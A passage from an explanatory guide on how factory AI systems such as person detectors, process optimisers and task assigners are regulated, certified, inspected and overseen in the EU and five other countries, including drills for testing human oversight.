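Suppose the supplier releases an update that makes the camera faster but worse at recognising fine cracks. Staff at the medicine plant must assess the change before installing it. If they approve it by mistake, the defective samples should reveal the problem during the first batch, as long as they include fine cracks. The furniture plant can let the update install automatically, and may not learn of the problem until a customer returns a chair with a split leg.

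EU product safety law still requires the furniture maker to analyse the chair's risks before sale and to investigate complaints. The maker is also liable if a defective chair injures somebody, even if nobody can prove negligence. But it doesn't have to show that its camera detects split legs, whereas the medicine plant needs evidence, before the product leaves, that its inspection works.

A furniture maker could voluntarily adopt the easiest of the medicine plant's precautions. It could run ten chair legs with known defects past the camera at the start of each shift, which would take a few minutes, and turn off automatic updates, which would take almost no effort.

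## What is required outside the European Union?

The United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have no general rule that a person must oversee factory AI, or that a factory must keep measuring a model's accuracy after installation. South Korea requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI, but that category rarely includes factory systems. In all five countries, older workplace safety laws require employers to protect people from dangerous machines, whether or not the machines use AI.

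| Country | Must a person oversee factory AI? | Must the factory monitor its performance? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general duty. Some state laws affect software that manages workers | No specific duty, but employers must deal with recognised hazards |
| China | No general duty | Employers must regularly test safety equipment. Policy encourages regular tests of AI |
| Japan | No general duty. Official guidelines for chemical plants give credit for human checks | No specific duty. The same guidelines recommend maintaining a model's quality in use |
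| South Korea | Only for high-impact AI | No general duty for AI, but industrial robots need periodic safety inspections |
| United Kingdom | No specific duty | No specific duty, but employers must assess risks and inspect some equipment |

### United States

The General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause is binding but doesn't mention AI. Suppose the person detector often misses workers in orange overalls. If its log shows three near misses and managers leave the robot running, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could cite the factory for ignoring a hazard it knew about. If nobody checks the detector, OSHA could still argue that the industry recognises the hazard, but its case would be harder to prove.

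The national robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is voluntary. OSHA lists R15.06 among consensus standards that "are NOT OSHA regulations". However, Mehta (2025) notes that the standard falls under the General Duty Clause. OSHA can therefore use it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it.

Parts 1 and 2 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 reproduce ISO 10218:2025 in full, according to ANSI, so they contain the same rules on protective stops and safety distances. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the trade body behind the standard, published them in September 2025. It has since added Part 3, on the use of robot cells, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. Part 3 covers safe operation and risk assessment by the factory, subjects that the two ISO parts leave largely to national workplace rules.

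Many US states run their own workplace safety programmes, which must be at least as effective as OSHA's and may be stricter. A company with plants in several states may therefore have to follow different rules for identical robot cells.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and covers both human oversight and monitoring. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations define and document how people will oversee an AI system, monitor its behaviour in production, and decide who may override it or switch it off if it performs badly. For the optimiser, a plant could do this by naming the shift operator as the person who may stop it and by checking its error in the liquid level every week. The framework sets no error limits, so the plant would have to choose its own.

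State laws on workplace AI mostly concern decisions about workers, so they affect the task assigner but not the person detector. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal. Employers there must also tell workers when they use AI for these decisions.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which many larger businesses must follow from January 2027, also cover the assignment of work. They apply if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid these rules by having a manager make the decision, but the manager must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it and must have authority to change the result. A supervisor who approves every roster unread would not meet that test. California thus treats human involvement as a way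 to avoid other duties, whereas the AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system that assigns tasks in any case.

### China

China's Work Safety Law, as amended in 2021, requires employers to maintain safety equipment, test it regularly and keep signed records. Employers may not switch off protective equipment that directly affects safety or falsify its data. A person detector that stops a robot probably counts as safety equipment, so a factory would have to test it regularly. The law doesn't specify how many people the detector may miss.

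China's binding rules for AI have less effect on factories. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public and exempt companies that use the technology only internally.

China's main policy on factory AI is the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other bodies drew it up on 25 December 2025, and MIIT posted it on 7 January 2026. Its main purpose is to spread the use of AI. By 2027, the government wants 1,000 advanced industrial AI agents and 500 widely used applications, and it wants machine tools and robots to make more decisions by themselves.

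An appendix advises manufacturers to try out a model in real production before relying on it, and to have a specialised team regularly assess its accuracy, delay and stability. The recommended measures for production systems include false alarms and failures to warn, which are more informative than overall accuracy, as the press-shop example showed. MIIT also encourages regular tests of large industrial models for accuracy, robustness and invented output. The appendix does not advise factories to have people approve or override the AI's decisions.

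This advice is not binding, but the policy also refers to binding laws. Under China's rules on industrial internet security, for example, companies grade their own systems, register information about them, undergo compliance evaluations and correct any problems. These rules concern cybersecurity, so a company could comply with them even if its inspection model became less accurate over time.

Chinese national standards can be mandatory, with numbers that begin "GB", or recommended, with numbers that begin "GB/T". The policy suggests several GB/T standards for assessing a manufacturer's readiness for AI, including one on the maturity of its data management. These standards help a company assess its own organisation, and don't set a detection rate for a camera. Provinces can add their own advice. In March 2026, Jiangsu issued guidelines on AI security in manufacturing, which the provincial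 government's *Jiangsu Formulates New Guidelines for AI Application Security in the Manufacturing Sector* (2026) describes as guidance for companies of different sizes.

China is planning more rules for AI. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said it would speed up a general AI law and establish safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, as Lianhe Zaobao's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* reports. Those standards could include monitoring after installation, but the agency has not yet published a text. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese news report, the plan includes transition periods, trials in individual sectors and disclosure of safety incidents. It also includes periodic reviews of how well the rules work, but not of each company's AI.

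### Japan

Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes has published the most detailed official method for assessing industrial AI, the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, whose second edition dates from March 2021. The guidelines cover machine learning in oil and chemical plants and are not binding. The ministries wrote them because companies couldn't tell whether AI was reliable enough to use. One plant owner told the ministries that it would trust AI only with unimportant equipment, which might not need inspecting anyway.

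The method works from the whole system down to the model. Take a model that looks for early signs of a fault:

1. The plant states what the system must achieve. It should detect coming faults early enough for staff to act, without raising so many alerts that they have no time to check them.
2. The plant translates this into requirements for the model, such as missing as few real faults as possible. It then sets one level for avoiding risk and another for performance.
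3. These levels determine how strictly the developers must work on eight aspects of quality, including the coverage of the training data and the model's stability.

The risk level is 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, depending on how much harm a wrong output could do and how closely people check the output. In the table below, "full assessment" means the plant must work out the required safety integrity level (SIL) for its safety systems, or change the design.

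| Worst result of a wrong output | AI acts directly | A person confirms the AI's decision | AI only supplies information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury or direct damage of at least ¥100 million | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Less severe injury needing medical care, or damage of at least ¥10 million | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Very slight injury, or damage below ¥10 million | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
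| As above, but people can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and negligible damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a bad valve setting from the optimiser could cause ¥5 million of damage but no injuries. While operators approve each setting, the risk level is 0.2. Once the model sets the valves by itself, the plant needs a full assessment. If independent interlocks would prevent the damage, the level is 0 with or without operator approval. A limiter that constantly corrects the model's output can also reduce the level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, if engineers designed it using conventional safety methods.

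The Japanese guidelines therefore require less of a model when a person approves its output. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system can still be high-risk even with that approval. The Japanese approach gives plants a reason to keep people involved, but the table sets the same level whether an operator checks every setting or approves them all without looking. Before relying on the lower level, a plant should therefore measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

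The guidelines prohibit giving a machine-learning model a safety function above SIL 1. The ministries based this limit on the state of international discussions in March 2021 and said they would update it in future revisions.

For monitoring, the plant should decide in advance how often to update the model, or what result will trigger an update, and how to test the new version. The ministries' reason is that plants change whenever they switch products or carry out maintenance.

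Japan's fire and disaster agency (FDMA, 2021) summarises seven cases in which companies applied the method. Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC used it for a model that examines images of pipes, and Chiyoda and Seibu Oil used it for one that predicts faults. Another case comes from Yokogawa and JSR, then the owner of the Yokkaichi plant. The oil company ENEOS and the AI developer Preferred Networks required their model to propose settings that kept production and energy efficiency above a certain threshold. They gave this requirement the highest performance level because they demanded so much of the model.

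In other factories, binding workplace rules require employers to install a fence or take equivalent measures if a robot could injure workers who touch it. Newer AI guidance remains voluntary. It includes a general guide for businesses from March 2026 and the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide to evaluating the safety of AI in robotics, *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026), published on 23 July.

### South Korea

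South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding and took effect with its enforcement decree on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI BASIC ACT GUIDELINE COMMENTARY SERIES (3)* (2025) explains that an AI system is high-impact if it is used in an area the act lists and is likely to have a significant effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

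The listed areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities and transport, but not manufacturing. The person detector in a car plant therefore does not meet the first test, even though a mistake could kill somebody. The government can add areas by presidential decree, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

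Some factory AI could still qualify as high-impact. One listed area covers judgements that significantly affect a person's rights, such as hiring, so software that decides whom to dismiss might qualify. An optimiser in a power plant might also qualify. A company that is unsure can ask the science ministry to decide.

The act requires companies that supply high-impact AI to manage its risks, explain its results, protect users, keep documents and provide for human supervision. These duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A factory that only uses a supplier's system will often count as a user. The supplier would then have to make supervision possible, but the factory might have no duty under the act to appoint a supervisor. The ministry, MSIT, promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

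For the person detector, workplace safety law matters more. Employers must normally put a fence at least 1.8 metres high around an industrial robot. They can use light barriers or similar devices where a conveyor leaves no room for a fence, and they don't need a fence if the labour ministry accepts that the robot meets Korean or international safety standards. Industrial robots also need periodic safety inspections, but these inspections were designed for machinery, so they may not reveal that a camera misses some workers.

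### United Kingdom

Britain has no separate rule on factory AI. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets goals and leaves employers to decide how to meet them, so it applies to any technology. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says employers must assess the risks of AI that affects workplace safety and reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE set out this approach in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

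Regulations from 1998 also require employers to inspect work equipment that could deteriorate dangerously. As with the similar EU directive, it is unclear whether this covers a detector that has become less accurate. HSE plans new guidance on AI in 2026/27, which may settle the question.

### Selling one person detector in every market

Suppose a European company builds the two-layer robot cell described earlier, in which a conventional laser scanner backs up the AI camera. It can use much the same physical design in all these markets because ISO 10218 is influential in each of them, but the approvals, documents and customer instructions have to change.

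| Market | What the builder must do differently from the EU version |
|---|---|
| United States | No notified body or CE marking. Document the cell against R15.06, and check state rules |
| China | Check Chinese national standards, and handle images and logs under Chinese data law |
| Japan | Show the customer how the cell replaces a fence. In a chemical plant, the guidelines rule out giving the model a function of SIL 2 or above |
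| South Korea | Show that the cell qualifies for an exception to the fence rule, and prepare it for periodic inspections. Check whether a customer in energy or another listed area makes the AI high-impact |
| United Kingdom | Meet British machinery regulations, which follow the EU's 2006 directive and have no special rules for self-evolving behaviour |

American customers carry most of the legal responsibility for workplace safety, so they need to know when the detector might fail. The builder should tell them which lighting and clothing it tested the detector with, and give them a procedure for testing the camera at the start of a shift. EU law already requires much of this information, so the builder can reuse it.

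SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, expects the country's manufacturing policy to demand "deep structural localization" from foreign suppliers, which may mean more than translating the manual. SESEC advises these suppliers to join the committees that draft Chinese standards. A builder will also find it easier to comply with Chinese data law if it processes camera images inside the factory instead of sending them to a server in Europe.

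The laser scanner is worth keeping in every market, because few suppliers could prove that a model alone reaches SIL 2, the safety integrity level that a large robot typically needs. If the builder removed the scanner for American customers to save money, it would have to maintain two safety designs and defend the weaker one after an accident.

Updates are harder to standardise. If the builder retrains the model to recognise orange overalls, a factory in Ohio could install the new version as soon as it had tested it, while a factory in Germany might have to wait for a notified body to approve it. The builder would have to support both versions and record which factory runs which. It should also warn the German factory immediately that the old version may not recognise orange overalls, since workers there could start wearing them long before the update is approved.

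## How is compliance checked in a factory?

Most checks on a robot cell with an AI person detector take place before the cell is sold. A notified body examines the detector, and the manufacturer checks the rest of the cell and is responsible for the whole cell. Once the cell is running, the employer has to inspect it, and public authorities usually get involved only after an accident or a complaint. None of these checks routinely measures how many people the detector misses after years of use.

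Suppose a German builder trains its own detector, gets a certificate for it on 1 October 2026 and delivers a cell to a car-parts factory in February 2027. The cell's third year of use would begin in February 2029.

### The technical file

Before selling a machine, the builder compiles a technical file with drawings, the risk assessment, the standards it used, test reports and the instructions. If the machine's safety depends on sensor data, Annex IV of the Machinery Regulation also requires, where appropriate, a description of the system's limits and of the data and methods used to develop and test it. For the detector, this description should include the postures, clothing and lighting that the builder tested, with the number of misses in each.

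The European Union requires manufacturers to keep the file for at least ten years and make it available to authorities. The factory receives only the instructions and the declaration of conformity, so if it wants the test results, it should ask for them in the purchase contract.

Authorities can also demand the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. Source code is less helpful for checking a learned model than for checking ordinary software. The regulation defines it as software in a programming language that humans can understand, and the millions of numbers in a trained neural network hardly fit that definition. An authority could read the program that feeds images to the model and still not know why the model fails to detect crouching people. It would probably learn more from the builder's test images and results, which it can request under its general right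 to information that demonstrates conformity.

Notified bodies don't have to check the emission figures in sales brochures because brochures are not part of the file, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). The same reasoning would apply to a brochure claiming that a camera detects 99.9% of people, so a buyer should ask for the test report behind the figure.

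### Self-assessment or a notified body

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. Under this procedure, called internal production control or module A, the manufacturer checks its own design, signs the declaration and affixes the CE marking without outside examination.

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions. Manufacturers may assess Part B products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. They must use a notified body for Part A products, whatever standards they follow. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the six categories in Part A. Point 5 covers machine-learning safety components sold separately, and point 6 covers machinery with such systems built in, but "in respect only of those systems".

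Both points refer to self-evolving behaviour, and it is disputed whether that includes models that have stopped learning. According to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), Commission officials said that what matters is whether the machine's reaction is predictable. That supports including the detector, since nobody can reliably predict how it will classify an unfamiliar image.

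| Product | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Fenced robot cell without AI | The manufacturer |
| Conventional laser scanner that detects people | The manufacturer if harmonised standards cover everything relevant, otherwise a notified body |
| AI person detector sold separately (point 5) | A notified body |
| Robot cell with the builder's own AI detector (point 6) | A notified body for the detector, the manufacturer for the rest |
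| Robot cell with a separately certified AI detector | The manufacturer, because a notified body has already assessed the detector |
| Task assigner that scores workers | The provider, under the AI Act from December 2027 |

Of the two systems, therefore, only the person detector needs an outside assessment, and for now only the task assigner has to be monitored continuously.

For point 6, the notified bodies have agreed to assess only the embedded system. The assessor examines whether the detector recognises people, but not whether the fence is high enough. This division is awkward because detecting someone helps only if the robot stops in time, which depends on its brakes and load. The builder should therefore give the assessor the robot's stopping time, and the certificate should state the longest stopping time assumed in the assessment.

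A builder that buys a certified detector does not need a notified body to assess the cell, so nobody outside the company has to check where it mounts the camera. If the assessor tested the detector at a height of three metres with a clear view, the certificate is weak evidence that the detector will work with a camera mounted behind a pillar.

Under the notified bodies' guidance, a manufacturer that adds a guard the law doesn't require must still meet all the requirements for guards, because workers may rely on it. Similar reasoning could apply if a builder tries to avoid the rules by presenting the AI camera as an optional extra on top of a laser scanner, because workers would probably rely on the camera too.

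### The three assessment routes

A manufacturer of a Part A product can choose between three routes.

| Route | What the notified body does | When it suits the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Type-examination (modules B and C) | Examines the design and a specimen. The manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches | The builder sells many identical cells |
| Full quality assurance (module H) | Approves and audits the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing | The builder releases new versions often and has a mature testing process |
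| Unit verification (module G) | Examines and tests one individual machine | The builder makes a single cell for one customer |

The routes produce different evidence about accuracy. Type-examination produces test results for one version of the model. Full quality assurance shows mainly that the builder has a sound method for developing and testing versions of the model. Unit verification can include tests on the customer's own machine, but these show only how the machine performed when it was tested.

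On all three routes, the notified body's identification number follows the CE marking. For example, 0123 is the number of the German testing company TÜV SÜD. A factory manager who sees 0123 on a cell can tell that TÜV SÜD was involved, but not whether it examined the whole cell.

A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years from the date of issue, even if the manufacturer obtained it before the Machinery Regulation applied. The German builder's certificate therefore expires on 1 October 2031, although the builder can't use it until 20 January 2027. It will still be valid throughout the cell's third year.

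Certificates issued under the 2006 directive also remain valid until they expire. If the product has to meet new requirements, the manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, cybersecurity or both, as the European Commission explained in April 2026.

A notified body that finds a detector inadequate must refuse the certificate and require corrections. It must also give relevant information about negative results to other bodies that assess similar products. This makes it harder for a builder to apply to one body after another until one approves the detector, although the builder can appeal.

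### How many notified bodies can assess AI?

TÜV SÜD announced that it was the first notified body under the Machinery Regulation. Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as ‘Notified Body’* (2025) reports that TÜV Rheinland had joined it by April 2025. These announcements don't show how many bodies may assess machine-learning safety functions, because each designation covers only certain categories. Euro Security's *7 Tips for Manufacturers and Operators* reports that TÜV SÜD is notified for "most of the points of Annex I", which leaves it unclear whether points 5 and 6 are included. A builder can check those two points in NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies.

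Euro Security also reports that TÜV SÜD developed its own procedures for testing AI because harmonised standards were missing. Other bodies may develop different procedures, so similar detectors may be certified after tests that are not equally demanding. For example, one body might require tests with crouching people in poor light, while another might accept a larger set of ordinary images.

It is also unclear how much a notified body must know about AI. The bodies' guidance says that a machinery assessor doesn't need full designation under the AI Act, but must meet the act's rules on independence and competent staff. The bodies agreed on this guidance while machinery was still in Section A of the act. Since the move to Section B, those rules no longer apply directly, and the European Union did not list them among the rules that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. The Machinery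 Regulation has its own rules on assessors' competence, but they were written for machinery in general.

Notified bodies for lifts and pressure equipment must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028 and specify which kinds of AI they can assess, such as systems that process images and video. Designations for machinery, by contrast, specify the procedures and the categories of machine. A body designated for point 6 could therefore have more experience with vibration data than with cameras, so a builder should ask which models it has tested.

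### The state of the standards

Assessors have few finished standards to work from. CEN-CENELEC reports that the first AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management (formerly prEN 18286), appeared only in July 2026. According to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), the standard is particularly relevant to providers of high-risk AI.

The standard was approved on 12 July 2026 but had not yet been cited in the Official Journal, so it gave no presumption of conformity at that point, according to an updated article by the software company Lumenova AI (2025). Once cited, it should give that presumption only for Article 17(1) of the AI Act, on quality management, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. A company could meet the standard by setting out who approves each retrained model and what tests the model must pass, but this would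 not show that the approved model detects enough people.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for AI providers | Published in July 2026, but not yet cited at that time |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, with publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, with comments closed in October 2026 |
| EN 50742 | Protecting machinery against corruption | In its final vote in October 2026 |
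| Standards for AI safety functions in machinery | Not yet defined | The Commission plans a separate request |

Machinery standards are also being revised. In April 2026, the Commission and its experts were checking about 670 existing standards against the new regulation, and the Commission had not yet published its first list of standards under it. The Commission will cite some standards with restrictions, for example because they don't cover the new AI requirements.

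A copyright dispute caused part of the delay. After a court ruling in March 2024 on public access to standards, CEN-CENELEC stopped offering machinery standards for citation until October of that year. Even then, problems remained for standards developed with ISO and IEC, which include most general machinery standards.

AI also had low priority among the committees. The Commission's January 2025 request for machinery standards included AI safety features, and the most urgent standards were due a year later. In April 2025, however, CEN-CENELEC's representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that few machines used it for safety. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that a separate request for AI in machinery should follow the Omnibus. If standards are still late, the Commission may adopt common specifications,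 which also give a presumption of conformity, but a Part A detector would still need a notified body.

### Installation and acceptance tests

A robot arm often arrives at the integrator as "partly completed machinery", which can't perform a specific application by itself. It comes with assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. The integrator then adds the gripper, camera and controls, and assesses the finished cell.

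Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that lacks only the software for its intended application already counts as machinery. The builder is therefore responsible for the detector even if the cell is delivered without its software and a technician loads the model on the factory floor.

Builders and customers usually agree on acceptance tests in their contract. They often test the cell once at the builder's site and again at the factory, where the light, layout and load may differ. Suppose the design assumes the robot stops 0.5 seconds after detection, but the customer's heavier gripper increases this to 0.6 seconds. A person walking at 1,600 mm per second covers another 160 mm in the extra 0.1 seconds, so the integrator must enlarge the detection zone or slow the robot down.

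The factory should also test the detector with people or dummies approaching from different directions. If it detects 300 out of 300 approaches, the same reasoning as for failure-free hours gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of similar approaches. An acceptance test of this size can reveal a badly mounted camera, but it can't confirm the integrity level, because 300 approaches is far fewer than the 30 million calculated earlier.

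The results are still useful as a baseline. If the factory records each position, posture and type of clothing, it can repeat the 300 approaches in the third year. Five misses would be clear evidence that something had changed, even if every certificate was still valid.

### Who is the manufacturer after a change?

A factory that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, so it needs a notified body if the modified cell falls under point 6. A factory that builds a cell for its own use is the manufacturer from the start.

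In a production line, the new duties can be limited to the part that the change affects. Suppose a factory substantially modifies one of six linked robot cells. If the factory's risk assessment shows that the change affects safety only in that cell, it doesn't have to reassess the other five. But if the modified robot can now reach into the next cell, the factory has to reassess that cell too.

The factory should record why it considered a change substantial or not. An inspector in the third year may find a retrained model, a new gripper and a repositioned camera. Without records, nobody may be able to show whether the builder planned these changes or whether the factory has unknowingly become the manufacturer.

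### The employer and the labour inspector

Once the cell is in use, workplace law requires the employer to maintain and inspect it. Labour inspectors check whether the employer does this. Under the International Labour Organization's Labour Inspection Convention of 1947, inspectors can enter workplaces without notice, question staff and examine records. They can also order immediate measures, or have them ordered, if workers are in imminent danger.

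An inspector can learn a lot about the detector without understanding neural networks:

- Does the model version on the controller match the one on the certificate or in a later approval?
- When did staff last test the detector, and with which clothing and postures?
- Has the factory changed its lighting, workwear or layout since the risk assessment?
- Who may stop the cell, and do workers on the night shift know this?

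At the April 2025 meeting, the trade unions' research institute ETUI noted that some detection systems required workers to wear special "detectable" clothing. A robot cell that relied on such clothing might not protect a visitor or delivery driver without it. An inspector could test this with a dummy in ordinary clothes.

### What market surveillance authorities can do

Labour inspectors check the workplace, while market surveillance authorities check the product and the companies that sell it. In some countries, one agency does both. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, market surveillance authorities can demand documents and access to a product's embedded software, inspect companies without notice, and buy samples under a cover identity to take them apart.

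Suppose the German builder's detector misses a worker in orange overalls in February 2029, and the authority has sufficient reason to believe that the product is dangerous. The procedure is as follows:

1. The authority evaluates the cell against all the relevant requirements, and the builder must cooperate.
2. If the cell fails, the authority orders the builder to correct it within a reasonable period and informs the notified body.
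3. The builder must correct every affected cell that it has sold in the EU.
4. If the builder fails to act, the authority restricts or bans sales, or has the product withdrawn or recalled. It also informs the public and the other EU countries.
5. If no country and no Commission objection follows within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must also restrict the product.

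An authority can act against a detector that meets all the requirements but is still dangerous. This power is useful for learned models because a builder may run every test an assessor could reasonably expect and still miss a dangerous combination of clothing and background.

The authority can also demand the records that the Machinery Regulation requires. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) warns that manufacturers have no information about what authorities expect from the data log, a complaint industry had already made in the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). An authority would learn more from a log of the minutes around each near miss, together with the laser scanner's readings for the same period, than from a year of detector decisions.

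Authorities also lack staff and money, which the Commission gave as one reason for revising the market surveillance rules. The joint campaigns that national authorities reported in April 2025 covered scissor lifts, circular saws, chainsaws and handheld lasers, but not AI. That choice is reasonable because those machines injure people in well-understood ways, but it means a builder of AI detectors is unlikely to face a routine inspection.

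### Penalties and enforcement so far

Under the Machinery Regulation, each EU country sets its own penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive and can include criminal penalties for serious infringements. These penalties apply to manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors. A factory that only uses the cell would instead face penalties under national workplace law.

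Under the AI Act, a provider or factory that breaches its main duties for a high-risk task assigner can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million.

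If a company builds a task assigner on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office supervises it instead of a national authority. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises, copy its records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. A factory that only uses the task assigner remains under national supervision.

No enforcement cases can exist under these AI requirements yet, because none of the requirements applies before January 2027. The nearest precedents come from other regulatory systems, such as the FDA's warning letter about unreviewed AI output and the seven cases in which Japanese companies applied their government's reliability guidelines. Neither is an independent audit of an AI safety function in a European factory.

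The Omnibus allows real-world tests of AI in machinery. These tests could serve as pilot audits, because they must follow a plan agreed with an authority. If authorities published the results, other inspectors could see which evidence was useful before they had to investigate an accident.

### Cybersecurity and management certificates

A supplier may also offer voluntary certificates. Certification to ISA/IEC 62443 can cover a product, the supplier's development process or a complete control system, and assessors can also examine an operating site. A product certificate shows which security functions are available, but the factory decides how to configure them. If technicians turn off the detector's file check because it slows start-up, the product certificate stays the same, but a site assessment should reveal the problem.

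For ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor examines how an organisation manages its AI. Certification normally starts with a two-stage audit, followed by yearly surveillance audits and a new certification audit after three years. Auditors work with samples, so if a supplier has 20 AI products, the auditor may look closely at only a few and may not include the person detector. The certificate may also cover only the supplier's software office and not the factory that uses the product.

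ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not replace the AI Act's quality management requirements. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the European bodies developed prEN 18286 separately because the Commission's AI Office found in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the act. The draft compares the two standards so that a certified company can reuse some of its existing procedures.

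| Document | What it shows | What it does not prove about the model today |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of conformity | The manufacturer takes responsibility for meeting the law | That anyone outside the company tested the model |
| Type-examination certificate | A notified body approved a particular design | That the factory's lighting and workwear match the test conditions |
| Full quality assurance approval | The manufacturer has an approved system for design and testing | That the installed version performs well in this cell |
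| Unit verification certificate | One machine passed its assessment | That it would still pass after three years |
| ISA/IEC 62443 product certificate | The product has certain security functions | That its detections are correct |
| ISA/IEC 62443 site certificate | The site met security requirements when assessed | That an unaltered model is still accurate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation manages AI systematically | That a particular model meets a particular detection rate |

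A buyer should therefore ask for a recent test result as well as the certificates. The detector's test result should state the model version, date, test conditions, number of approaches and number of misses.

### Testing oversight in practice

Documents can show that a factory has appointed an overseer, but not whether that person would intervene in time. An inspector could test this with a drill in which the overseer has to stop the system. Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation requires such a drill, but a factory could also run its own and show an inspector the results.

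For the optimiser, a drill could work like this:

1. Engineers calculate how quickly a wrong valve setting could become dangerous.
2. On a simulator, they make the AI hold a valve in the wrong position during an ordinary shift.
3. An observer measures how long the operator takes to notice the problem and stop the AI.
4. The observer checks whether normal control takes over and whether the log records the intervention.

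Suppose the liquid level is at 80%, rises by two percentage points a minute and must not exceed 87%. The operator has three and a half minutes to act. An operator who notices the problem after one minute but then spends five minutes phoning a manager for permission fails the drill. The plant needs to give its operators clear authority to stop the AI. More training on the software would not help much, because the operator recognised the fault.

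If operators pass ten drills in a row, their true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The factory should therefore run drills on different shifts and with different faults, and investigate each slow response instead of relying only on the pass rate.

The robot cell needs a different test, because nobody can stop the robot in time if the detector misses a person at close range. The inspector should test the detector and the emergency stop separately. If a dummy enters the cell and the robot stops, the laser scanner may have caused the stop while the AI camera missed the dummy. The inspector therefore has to look at the camera's signal, or check that the robot slows down before the dummy reaches the scanner's zone. For the emergency stop, the inspector can check whether workers can reach the button, whether the whole cell stops, and whether the robot stays stopped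 when the button is released.

Seeded defects are a good way to test whether inspectors catch the inspection model's mistakes. Suppose a factory takes 20 cracked panels that the model has wrongly passed and mixes them into the sample its inspectors re-examine, and the inspectors find 14. Their measured catch rate is 70%, but with so few panels the true rate could be anywhere between about 46% and 88%. Repeating the test over several months would narrow that range and show whether attention drops on night shifts.

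For the task assigner, an inspector could give supervisors ten proposed rosters, three of which assign heavy lifting to someone with a recorded medical restriction. The supervisors should have their usual screens and no more than their usual time. If they approve the faulty rosters, the inspector should find out whether the screen hid the restriction, whether they had too little time or whether they were afraid to overrule the software.

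Staff should know that such tests take place, but not when. The factory should agree with workers' representatives that it will not use the results to discipline individuals. Otherwise inspectors may reject every doubtful panel for fear of being caught missing a crack, and the test would not measure how well they find cracks.
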